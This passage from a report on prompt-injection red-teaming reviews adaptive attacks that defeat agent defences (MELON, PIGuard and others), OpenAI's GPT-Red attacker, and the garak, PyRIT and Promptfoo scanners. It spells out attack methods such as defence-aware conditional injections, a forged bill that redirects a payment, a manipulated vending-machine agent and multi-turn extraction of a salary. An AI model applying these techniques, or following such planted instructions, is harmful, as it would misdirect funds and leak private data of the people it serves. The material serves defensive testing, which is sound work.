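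| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model in a similar way and reports a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | About 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a second model from repeating a secret key | Defence bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
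| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The attack on MELON is a good example of adaptation. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking only for a summary, and assumes that a planted instruction will cause the same tool call in both runs. Given this information, the attacker model wrote injections that told the agent to carry out the attacker's goal unless it was summarising. A fixed list compiled before MELON would be unlikely to contain such an attack.

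Nasr and colleagues conclude from these results that a defence designed or trained with a small set of known attacks can learn to recognise those attacks without becoming harder to fool. A model that handles only familiar cases is still of some use in most areas of machine learning, but an attacker can choose unfamiliar ones. Image recognition researchers had the same problem in the 2010s, when they repeatedly published defences that variants of known attacks soon defeated. The results for GPT-5 Mini support the argument. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

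The researchers used different benchmarks and attack methods, so the table's percentages, such as 98% for RPO and 71% for PIGuard, can't be used to rank the defences. The success rate also depends on the model behind the defence. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Many of the high percentages are therefore partly due to models that are easy to attack.

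Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. That much power wasn't always necessary, since successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. A larger advantage was that the attacker, unlike a stranger who sends an email, could see the agent's output and, in tests of the filters, the filter's confidence score.

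Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. They did so because their attack would certainly fail in most of the selected scenarios, and noted that such systems can do fewer tasks. When Ma and colleagues later tested CaMeL, neither fixed nor adaptive attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 67% to 26%.

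### AutoDojo: adaptive attacks on a small budget

Ma and colleagues accept the case against fixed tests but object that the study by Nasr and colleagues relied partly on people, which makes it hard to repeat. Their alternative, AutoDojo, automates the whole attack. The attacker controls one text the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, but doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask for. It learns only how many times each version of the text worked across a set of user requests.

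AutoDojo starts with known attacks and ranks them by success. In each round, a language model reads the ranking, suggests why some attacks worked and what kind of defence may be active, and writes one new version. The harness tests it and adds it to the ranking. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model and stopped after six rounds. Each round needs one agent run for every user request in the set.

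The results cover ten defences and five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, from 7% to 15% against Protect AI's filter, and from 13% to 33% against DataFilter, a model that tries to remove injected instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

One test case shows how PIGuard fails. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the money to go to another account. The fixed attack inserts orders to the agent into the bill, and PIGuard deletes most of the inserted text. AutoDojo's version contains no orders. It looks like ordinary billing information with a changed account number, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker. A filter that looks for instructions can't catch this, because a real bill also states where to send the money.

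The wording of the user's request matters for the same reason. With the PIGuard defence on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, 31% when the agent had to find some details in a document, and 54% when the document determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, based on four user tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The order was the same without a defence.

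When Ma and colleagues showed the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28% to 23%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and produced texts that no longer persuaded the agent. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the rate slightly, to 31%.

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack, for example 52% against 59% on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. Ma and colleagues did not let AutoDojo return any of its starting texts, so that they could measure what the rewriting added. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so testers should run both attacks and report the higher result.

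AutoDojo was stronger than RL-Hammer and PISmith against most defences when all three had the same small budget. A small budget disadvantages RL-Hammer and PISmith, which were designed for long training, so Ma and colleagues also trained each on its published schedule. Both improved, PISmith by a lot, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight of the defences. The team ran most experiments only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

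### GPT-Red: training attacker and defenders together

A developer with much larger resources can also let the defence change during training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each scenario had a threat model that defined which text GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a file, a web banner or the body of an email, and what counted as success.

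In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the system's training as the largest documented training run for language model safety. It used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which train models further after their initial training on text. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent criminals from using it, so outside testers can't use it either.

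To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. GPT-Red had not seen any of them in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human participants did so in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite nine months earlier, when people beat an automated search. The two comparisons used different targets and scenarios, and the attacker model in the earlier search had no special training. OpenAI's post does not give the number of attempts each side made, so the gap does not measure skill per attempt. Even so, human testers can no longer be assumed to be the strongest attackers.

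GPT-Red has also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make the agent order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

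OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An earlier version of GPT-Red had found a kind of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities, so the model had not become safer merely by refusing more.

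GPT-Red had finished its own training before it supplied attacks for GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% figure measures resistance to an attacker the new model had learned from. An attacker trained afterwards against GPT-5.6 could do better. OpenAI's plan allows for this by training a stronger GPT-Red to use on later models. The figure also covers only direct injections, whereas the email attack is indirect. OpenAI reports that its latest model resists more than 97% of attacks on several of its benchmarks for indirect injections in browsing and developer tools.

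### PIPETTE: when a larger collection trains a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested the assumption that training on successful attacks should use as many of them as possible. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

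The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They attacked both copies with three methods that had not supplied training examples: TAP, the genetic search and the fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. They recorded the most successful of the three. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's goal in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

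He and colleagues think repetition is at least part of the cause. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for using it again. Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker achieved this variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist a few techniques well but remain vulnerable to others.

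Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already observed, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, that earlier automated methods produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. They proposed generating a varied set of goals first and then finding effective attacks for each.

To look for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and condensed the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well this list explained attacks from outside the collection. If the tools had kept finding useful techniques, the score should have risen throughout training. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B it levelled off at about 0.2, and for PISmith it stayed flat or fell after an early stage.

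PIPETTE, the system built by He and colleagues, rewards a successful attack more if the techniques already on its list don't explain it. On Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools. The copy trained on them with the same method failed in only 8 of the 40 tasks, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. This result fits the repetition explanation but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled their attempts. They acknowledge that repetition may not be the only cause and that nobody has checked the language model's technique scores against human judgement.

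The sample is also small. If the 19 and 11 failures came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers repeated the comparison with another training method and with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in two of these three further tests, by one and two tasks out of 40, and the stronger defence in the third, by one task. The results are therefore weak evidence that more attacks can make a defence worse, but stronger evidence that more attacks don't reliably make it better, since PISmith's larger collections brought no clear advantage in any of the four tests.

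The rates of 19 and 11 in 40 don't apply to agents in general either, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple fixed attacks had already succeeded with the original Qwen3-4B. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that companies whose supplier advertises tests with thousands of successful attacks should ask how many of them were really the same attack.

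## Scanning with a library of known attacks: garak

A scanner is a program that sends many attacks to a target and reports which ones succeeded. One of the best known is garak, a free, open-source scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. Version 0.18.0, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, each testing for one kind of weakness. Many probes send a fixed set of prompts taken from published research, so a scan mainly tests a target against attacks that are already public.

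Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. At the time, people who tested language models depended on researchers choosing to publish their attack code, and they heard about new techniques mostly on Twitter and Discord. Much of the published code needed heavy changes before it would run on another model. Anyone can add an attack to garak as a short piece of Python, which then runs against any system that garak can reach.

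### The parts of garak

garak consists of six kinds of plugin. A generator connects it to the target, which can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial model or a complete application behind a web address. A probe writes the prompts. Buffs change those prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing them, encoding them in Base64 or translating them into another language and back.

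A detector then checks each reply for the failure the probe is meant to cause. Some detectors search for keywords and others are trained classifiers. One checks whether the software packages that a model recommended exist, because an attacker could register a missing name and publish malicious code under it. An evaluator turns the detectors' scores into a pass or a fail, so the detectors and the evaluator together serve as the judge.

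The harness manages the scan and decides which detectors to run on which probes. By default, it uses the detectors that each probe recommends. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative harness that pairs every chosen probe with every chosen detector.

### One probe from command to report

The probe HijackHateHumans belongs to a family called promptinject, which uses the framework that Perez and Ribeiro built for their study of goal hijacking. Each prompt sets a harmless task, such as extracting keywords from a text, but the text contains an order to print a hateful sentence about humans. To run this probe on one of OpenAI's smaller models, a tester types:

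`python3 -m garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --spec probes.promptinject.HijackHateHumans`

The first option selects the generator, the second the model and the third the probe. Without the third option, garak runs every probe that is active by default. To scan the email assistant from the earlier examples, the tester would set the target type to `rest` and describe the assistant's web interface in a short file. Older guides use different options. For example, garak's command-line reference from May 2026 uses `--probes` instead of `--spec`.

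The framework can produce thousands of prompts, so garak uses only a selection of them in HijackHateHumans. A separate probe, HijackHateHumansFull, sends the complete set and is off by default. Both probes can set sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Buffs run only if the tester asks for them. The promptinject prompts use capital letters for emphasis, so a buff that converts them to lower case would show whether the capitals matter.

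garak stores each prompt in a record called an attempt and sends it to the target five times by default, because the replies vary. The detector for this probe, AttackRogueString, searches every reply for the hateful sentence and ignores differences in capitalisation. garak scores a reply 1.0 if the sentence is there and 0.0 if it isn't. The evaluator compares the score with a threshold, which the tester can change.

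For each prompt, garak keeps a record called an *attempt*, which ends up containing the prompt, the name of the probe, all the replies and a list of scores for each detector. garak writes each attempt to a run log twice, once when the replies arrive and again after evaluation, so a tester who counts the lines will count every prompt twice. When a probe and detector have finished, garak adds a line with their totals. At the end, it produces a web page that summarises the run.

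A second file, the hit log, contains only the attempts that succeeded. garak's *Prompt injection* explains one entry from an older scan of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The scan took about nine minutes on an old laptop and evaluated 1,000 replies. The most successful of the three probes got its sentence into about a fifth of them.

The entry gives the probe, the keyword-extraction prompt, GPT-2's reply and the sentence that the detector found. The reply begins by copying the planted order, including the instruction to print something, and then drifts into unrelated text. The tutorial interprets this as GPT-2 abandoning the keyword task to follow the order, but GPT-2 may only have been repeating its input, as small models often do. AttackRogueString can't distinguish copying an order from following it, so testers should read some of the hit log before they report a failure rate.

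### How to read a result line

For each probe and detector, garak prints a verdict, the number of replies that passed and the total number of replies. Suppose HijackHateHumans ends with FAIL and 780/840. The verdict is FAIL because one bad reply is enough. Here 60 replies contained the hateful sentence, so the attack success rate per reply is 60/840, or 7.1%.

The 840 replies came from 168 prompts, at five replies per prompt. The 60 failures could come from as few as 12 prompts that worked every time or as many as 60 that each worked once, so between 7.1% and 35.7% of the prompts can break the target. The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying.

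garak's *Reporting* therefore defines a second measure, hit@k, which estimates how often at least one of k tries with the same prompt succeeds. If a prompt received n replies and c of them were hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A prompt with one hit in five replies has a hit@1 of 20%, a hit@3 of 60% and a hit@5 of 100%. garak averages these values over all prompts and by default prints hit@1 and hit@5 next to the success rate.

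If there are at least 30 results, garak also prints a 95% confidence interval. For 60 failures in 840 replies, the interval would be roughly 5% to 9%. It accounts for chance and for the detector's errors, if garak has measured them. It applies only to the prompts in the probe.

Two result lines can also refer to the same replies. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, a profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, and several detectors checked them. All 20 passed the detector for insulting references to animals, and 17 passed the detector for insults about mental disability. Adding up the totals would count the same replies several times.

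Results can differ greatly between probes that seem almost identical. AVID (2026) records a scan in which rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI, passed on only 37 of 256 replies to HijackHateHumans, an attack success rate of 86%. On HijackKillHumans, which uses the same framework with a different sentence, the model passed on 138 of 256, an attack success rate of 46%, according to another AVID record. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed on 98 of 256 replies to HijackHateHumans, according to AVID. That is better than rnj-1-instruct did on the same probe but worse than it did on HijackKillHumans, so comparing two models on different probes can easily rank them in the wrong order.

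A score of 840/840 would mean only that the target never printed this sentence in reply to these prompts. The same target might still follow a more polite instruction, or one that arrives in an email. A model that can't decode an attack also passes. This probably explains why ChatGPT failed far more of the encoding tests than text-babbage-001, a small and much older OpenAI model, in the example scans that accompany garak.

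### What the probes test

The table lists the main probe families for injection, leakage, unsafe output and agents.

| Area | Family | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | promptinject | Whether an order inside a harmless task makes the model print a chosen sentence |
| Injection | latentinjection | Whether the model follows an instruction buried in a document that it has to summarise or translate |
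| Injection | encoding | Whether the model decodes and repeats text in Base64, Morse code, Braille and similar forms |
| Injection | goodside (Tag probe) | Whether the model follows instructions in characters that people can't see |
| Leakage | leakreplay | Whether the model can complete passages from newspaper articles and books, which suggests that it memorised them |
| Leakage | divergence | Whether a request to repeat a word endlessly makes the model print other data |
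| Leakage | sysprompt_extraction | Whether the model reveals its system prompt |
| Unsafe output | web_injection | Whether the model writes links, images or scripts that could leak data or run code in a browser |
| Unsafe output | exploitation | Whether the model passes on database commands or template code that other software might execute |
| Unsafe output | ansiescape | Whether the model prints control codes that can disrupt the terminal or program that displays them |
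| Agents | agent_breaker | Whether a user can get an agent to misuse its tools |

The latentinjection probes most closely resemble the attack on the email assistant. garak places an instruction in a financial report, a résumé, a legal text or a set of facts about the Eiffel Tower, and asks the model to summarize or translate it. The attack succeeds if a certain phrase or web address appears in the reply. The model has no mailbox or private file in these tests, so they can show that the model follows planted instructions but not that it would forward anything.

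Some of garak's web_injection probes test for the image-address leak described earlier by trying to get the model to write an image link that contains a summary of the conversation. Another probe covers links that the user has to click, and others try to insert a script. A hit on an image probe shows that the model can produce such a link, but the link leaks data only if the interface displaying the reply loads outside images.

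The system prompt probe has a similar limitation. garak gives the model up to 50 system prompts from public collections and tries to extract them, and its detector measures how much of their text reappears. By default this tests how readily the model reveals system prompts in general, so a company would still have to test its own prompt.

garak also has many jailbreak probes. Some of them use the search methods described in the previous section, but a default scan doesn't run the searches. In the table of probes that NVIDIA publishes for an earlier version, the default entries for GCG and TAP are "cached" ones, which send attacks that those methods found in earlier runs. The versions that search for new attacks on the current target are off unless the tester selects them. A report that lists "GCG: pass" may therefore mean only that some old suffixes failed.

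### Beyond fixed prompts

Whether a reply counts as a failure often depends on the application. A chatbot for pharmacists should discuss dangerous doses, while a homework tutor for children probably shouldn't. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer kind of scan in which the tester chooses the behaviours to test for. In garak's terms, each behaviour is an intent, which is separate from the technique, or how the attack presents the request.

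One technique is a role-play in which the user asks the model to imitate a beloved relative. Each intent in garak's list comes with a short request, such as one for a software product key, which the probe inserts into the role-play. The tester can choose one intent or a whole category, such as illegal behaviour. By default, garak uses all the intents in its safety branch. The report then has a grid of techniques and intents, which might show that the role-play gets the model to produce product keys but not hate speech, a difference that a single success rate would hide.

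Context-aware scanning also considers what the target does without any attack, which garak calls its policy. If a model gives out product keys when asked plainly, obtaining them through role-play doesn't show that the role-play had any effect. garak doesn't yet have tests for every behaviour on its list, and in July 2026 its developers called the feature experimental and incomplete. Companies have nevertheless begun to use intents. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains how to run an intent-based test through garak on the company's OpenShift AI platform. The customer can submit a model with or without its guardrails (the filters placed around it) and supplies a second model as the judge.

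Other probes generate new attacks during the scan. An early one, atkgen, uses a model that Derczynski and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations in which other models had failed. This model sends the target messages to try to provoke toxic language, adapting each message to the target's replies.

The agent_breaker probe does something similar with tools. The tester supplies a description of the agent's purpose and tools, or garak prompts the agent to list its tools. An attacker model then looks for a way to misuse each tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the attacker model revises it based on all previous attempts and tries again in a new conversation, with a default limit of five attempts per tool. An agent with ten tools would face at most 50 attempts under the default settings, far fewer than the roughly 250 per task that He and colleagues used for their searches. The probe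 is off by default.

This probe sends its attacks as user messages, so it doesn't test what happens when a stranger plants instructions in an email. A model reads the agent's reply and judges, with a confidence of at least 0.7, whether the attack worked. It doesn't inspect the mailbox or the files, so it can miss an action that the agent doesn't mention. Testers should run this probe on a copy of the agent with dummy accounts.

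### Comparison with reference models

A pass rate of 70% is hard to interpret on its own, because some attacks work on almost every model and others on almost none. garak's *Calibration* explains how the tool compares a target with a set of reference models. The developers choose recent models of different sizes, from 1 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, with no more than two from any one provider. They prefer models with public weights, because those are the easiest to test. The strongest closed models may therefore be missing, so a target that compares well with the reference set could still be weaker than those models.

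For each combination of probe and detector, garak calculates

z = (p − μ) / σ,

where p is the target's pass rate, μ the average pass rate of the reference models and σ their standard deviation. If the reference models pass 60% of the time on average with a standard deviation of 15 points, a target that passes 75% of the time has a z-score of +1. garak sets a minimum for σ, since the formula would otherwise break down whenever all the reference models had the same pass rate.

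A target can get a high z-score and still be unsafe. If the reference models pass 10% of the time and the target passes 30%, the target may get an excellent z-score even though 70% of attacks succeed. A target can also get a poor z-score on a probe it passes 97% of the time, if almost every other model passes every time. garak therefore grades both the pass rate and the z-score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and uses the lower grade when it combines results.

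Scores from different versions of garak aren't comparable, because a new version can bring new probes, a new set of reference models and new boundaries between the grades. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, no garak score is stable over time, and this is intentional. For example, garak's single overall score will most likely get worse with each new version even if the target stays the same. Probe names can also change meaning. In the older tutorial with GPT-2, HijackHateHumans sent the complete set of prompts and a "Mini" probe sent a selection of them, but today HijackHateHumans sends the selection. A company that wants to know whether a new system prompt helped should scan the application with the old and new prompts, using the same garak version and settings.

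### When a scanner is useful

The main argument for garak is that it takes little work. A tester can install it with one command and point it at a model, and garak's *Our Features* emphasises that the scan needs no supervision. The scan covers far more kinds of weakness than a small team could test by hand, and it is easy to repeat. Finding a failure can be useful even if the attack is old, because criminals can also read published attacks, and a target that is vulnerable to one needs attention at once.

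A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, as with any fixed list of attacks. Derczynski and colleagues warned that a fixed plan can make an audit "brittle" and covers only a small part of what someone could type. The adaptive probes reduce this problem, but a tester has to switch most of them on, supply an attacker model and pay for the extra queries.

garak also knows little about the application. If the tester connects it to the whole email assistant, the scan includes the assistant's system prompt and filters, but most of the probes still try to make it print a stock phrase or write a suspicious link. None of them knows which files are private or who may receive them. *Mind the Gap*, a study of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, suggests how much this can matter. Attacks on the models alone succeeded 39% and 50% of the time, respectively. When the models worked as agents, the researchers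 found weaknesses that had not appeared in the tests of the models alone, and attack success was 24–60% higher when the agents called tools. To find out whether a stranger's message can get a private file out of the email assistant, a tester has to build a test for that assistant.

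## Building tests for one application: PyRIT, Promptfoo and similar tools

A test built for one application needs attacks and success rules that fit its data, tools and users. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free Python toolkit, supplies parts for building such a test. Promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, writes attacks from a description of the application. A newer system from the security company Dreadnode uses an AI agent to assemble the whole test from a plain-language request.

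### The parts of PyRIT

PyRIT stands for Python Risk Identification Tool. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that Microsoft's red team had already used the tool in more than 100 operations. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists 1.2.1 as the current version in early December 2026.

PyRIT has six main parts, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. Datasets hold the attacker's objectives and templates for known jailbreaks. A target is anything PyRIT can send input to, such as a bare model, a complete application reached over the web or through an automated browser, or a storage account where the tester leaves a document for the application to find. Converters change the form of an input, for example by translating it, turning it into a Word file or laying it over an image, and a tester can chain several together. An attack is the procedure that combines these parts and determines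 what to send next. A scorer evaluates the result, and a memory database stores every message, reply and score.

Because the parts are interchangeable, a tester can change only the attack while keeping the same objective and scorer, or run the same attack before and after a developer rewrites the system prompt. But the tester has to choose the parts, and a poor choice produces a weak test.

In their 2024 paper, Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the design on levels 1 to 4 of Gandalf, an online game in which the player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game adds defences from one level to the next. This kind of test is easy to automate because a program can check for the exact password. Most applications have no password like this, so the tester has to decide what counts as a leak and often has to plant something recognisable.

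### One multi-turn attack on the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant can open a payroll file, but its system prompt tells it not to discuss salaries with anyone outside the payroll team. A tester wants to know whether another employee could persuade it to break this rule. She sets up a copy of the assistant with a dummy payroll file and gives one fictional colleague a salary of £61,437, a number that appears nowhere else.

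The objective is to make the assistant reveal that salary, and the objective target is the assistant's web interface. PyRIT also needs an adversarial target, the model that writes the attacker's messages. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* recommends a model without content moderation, because other models may refuse the task. The tester chooses RedTeamingAttack, the simplest of PyRIT's adaptive attacks, and allows five turns.

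The adversarial model receives the objective and writes an opening message, perhaps a harmless question about how the company sets pay. PyRIT applies any converter the tester has added, such as translation into Finnish, then sends the message to the assistant and stores the message and the reply in memory. The scorer searches the reply for the number 61,437 and doesn't find it. The adversarial model then receives the reply and writes a different kind of message, for example one posing as a payroll clerk who has lost access to the file. The loop ends when the number appears or the five turns run out. The tester gets the outcome, the number of turns, the final score and the whole conversation.

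An attack may fail because the attacker is weak rather than because the target is secure. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an adversarial model had two turns to obtain instructions for a firebomb. It first asked for a "fiery" drink and received a margarita recipe. With one turn left, it asked for the weapon outright, and the target refused. Microsoft keeps the limits low so that the examples run quickly, but a real test with such a limit would count the failure of a clumsy attempt as evidence of the target's security. The example also uses the target model to score its own reply, whereas a tester would normally use a different model.

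The attack through a stranger's email needs two targets. PyRIT first sends the planted message to the dummy mailbox, then sends the user's request for a summary to the assistant. Microsoft describes the same arrangement with a storage account, where memory keeps the document's address for use in a later step. The adversarial model can still revise its text over many rounds, but each round is a new email instead of another chat message. The scorer has to inspect the outbox instead of the assistant's reply. Testers will probably have to write the mailbox connection and the outbox check themselves.

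### Ready-made scans and the graphical interface

Microsoft has since added two ways to use PyRIT that require less programming. According to Microsoft, the command-line scanner takes a scenario, a target and a configuration. A scenario combines objectives, attacks and scorers for one purpose, such as testing for leaks.

Microsoft's *Scenarios* listed ten of these packages in June 2026. The leakage scenario offers 12 techniques, including TAP, PAIR and several versions of Crescendo, for extracting training data, personal data or other confidential information. Another scenario copies garak's encoding probe. An adaptive scenario uses an epsilon-greedy rule, which usually picks the technique that has worked best so far but occasionally picks one at random, in case a neglected technique works better. Most scenarios also send each objective in plain form, so the tester can see whether the technique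 made a difference.

The default runs are small, with most scenarios taking at most four objectives from each dataset. The adaptive scenario has seven datasets and tries up to three techniques per objective, so a default run makes at most 84 attempts, plus the plain versions. That is enough to show whether the setup works and to catch obvious weaknesses. None of the ten scenarios planted instructions in a document or email for the target to read, so a team that relied on them would have missed the attack through a stranger's email.

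Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* describes how testers can add their own scenarios to the scanner's list. This is probably the best use of the scanner for a company with one application to protect. An engineer writes the mailbox test once, and colleagues can repeat it with a single command.

PyRIT's graphical interface, CoPyRIT, runs in a browser and is meant for people who attack by hand. Its most useful feature is branching. If the assistant refuses the fourth message of a conversation, the tester can copy the conversation through the third message and try a different fourth, without repeating the start and hoping for the same replies. According to Microsoft, CoPyRIT labels each attack with its operator's name and makes it read-only for everyone else, although a colleague can continue from a copy. Testers can filter past attacks by outcome, converter or operator.

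*PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 was released on 24 July 2026 and that this version renamed core concepts, removed old interfaces and changed how memory stores conversations. Scripts and saved results from earlier versions need converting. Many online tutorials predate the change and use names that no longer work.

### How well PyRIT tests agents

In a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, assessed how useful PyRIT is for testing agents. Its report, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), puts PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming work, such as sending attacks and scoring replies, 80% for testing how an agent's model responds to malicious prompts, 40% for checking what the agent actually does, and 30% for reporting. These percentages appear to be the assessors'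 overall judgements, since they aren't based on a count of tests.

The 40% reflects the assessment's most important finding, that PyRIT doesn't monitor tool calls on its own. If an agent replies that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can record and score that reply, but it can't detect whether the agent called the firewall's controls.

The 80% seems generous given the tests that the assessment proposes. Its tool-misuse suite has 20 prompts that openly ask for things like a bank transfer or administrator permissions for the user, and a model then judges whether the reply was a refusal. The configured target is an ordinary model endpoint, with no bank or user database behind it. A refusal shows that the model declines a blunt request, but it gives little evidence of how an agent with a payment tool would respond to a forged invoice. The memory-poisoning suite has a similar weakness. Its prompts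 state that the model received some permission in the past, but none plants anything in an agent's stored notes for a later session to pick up.

Some of the assessment's complaints were out of date when it appeared in June 2026. Its code uses PyRIT's old "orchestrators" and a database called DuckDB, while Microsoft's documentation from the same month describes attack classes and the scanner. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog from two months earlier, counted more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies in PyRIT, yet the Alliance says that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns. PyRIT also now connects to models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, though the Alliance found native support for few targets beyond Azure, OpenAI and general web interfaces.

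Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) advises teams to record the agent's real tool calls separately and compare them with what the agent said. For the email assistant, a tester could simply read the dummy mailbox's outbox after every attempt. Microsoft's Foundry cloud platform also has a commercial testing service built on PyRIT, which Microsoft (2025) extended to agents in a public preview in November 2025.

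### Promptfoo: attacks written from a description

Promptfoo starts from a configuration file instead of a program. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes it as a tool for reproducible tests, in which the tester defines the target and test cases in a structured text file and Promptfoo generates attacks and grades the replies. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which sells a competing product, but this part of their description is uncontroversial.

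The tester first describes the application's purpose. For the email assistant, the tester might write that employees use it, that it can read mail, open files on a shared drive and send messages, and that only the payroll team may see salaries. A language model uses this description to write the attacks. These might include a prompt that garak doesn't have, such as a message from a manager who needs a colleague's salary for a budget meeting in ten minutes.

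Plugins determine what Promptfoo tests for. Separate plugins generate attempts to obtain personal data, extract the system prompt, or make the application exceed the user's permissions. A tester can also write a company rule and have Promptfoo generate attempts to make the application break it. Strategies determine how the attack reaches the target. The manager's request can be sent as written, in Base64, in another language, or spread over a conversation, as in Crescendo. A plugin roughly corresponds to a dataset of objectives in PyRIT, and a strategy to a converter or an attack.

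The separation makes it easy to see which part of a defence failed. If the assistant refuses the plain request for a salary but answers the translated one, the rule works in the original language but works badly in others. If it answers both, the rule isn't working. But the number of tests grows quickly. Four plugins with ten attacks each give 40 plain attacks, and two strategies that each produce one new version of every attack bring the total to 120.

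The description limits how good the attacks can be. If the tester forgets to mention that the assistant can also edit calendars, the generator probably won't produce attacks on the calendar. Testers who write the description from the developer's own documentation can repeat the developer's omissions. Comparing the list of tools with the application's actual permissions can help catch them.

Since the configuration is a text file, developers can store it with the application's code and have their build system run the tests on every change. This is useful because a small edit to a system prompt can undo an existing protection. To compare two versions fairly, the team should run the same saved attacks on both. It should also generate new attacks from time to time.

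It is harder to decide whether a failed test should automatically block a change. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, a run of 120 attacks on a perfectly safe application has a 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%, chance of at least one false alarm. Developers who see false alarms in most runs will soon ignore real ones. Rubinlake therefore advises against letting PyRIT block releases and recommends nightly runs that a security engineer reviews. The same advice applies to any tool that uses a model as judge. A rule that checks for a planted salary or a message in the outbox makes far fewer mistakes, so a team could reasonably let such a test block a release.

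OpenAI acquired Promptfoo in 2026, so it now owns a tool that many people use to test its models and those of its competitors. It could, in principle, choose default attacks that its own models handle well. It is more likely to bias the results unintentionally, because it has good reason to train its models on the best attacks available, including Promptfoo's. A model trained on attacks from one generator may do well on that generator's tests without being equally resistant to attacks from others.

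Promptfoo is open source, so outsiders can check its published plugins for favouritism, but they can't check what data OpenAI used to train its models. Similar concerns apply to PyRIT and garak because their owners, Microsoft and NVIDIA, also develop models. A buyer comparing models from several companies should therefore use at least two tools with different owners, along with some unpublished attacks.

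### Other frameworks

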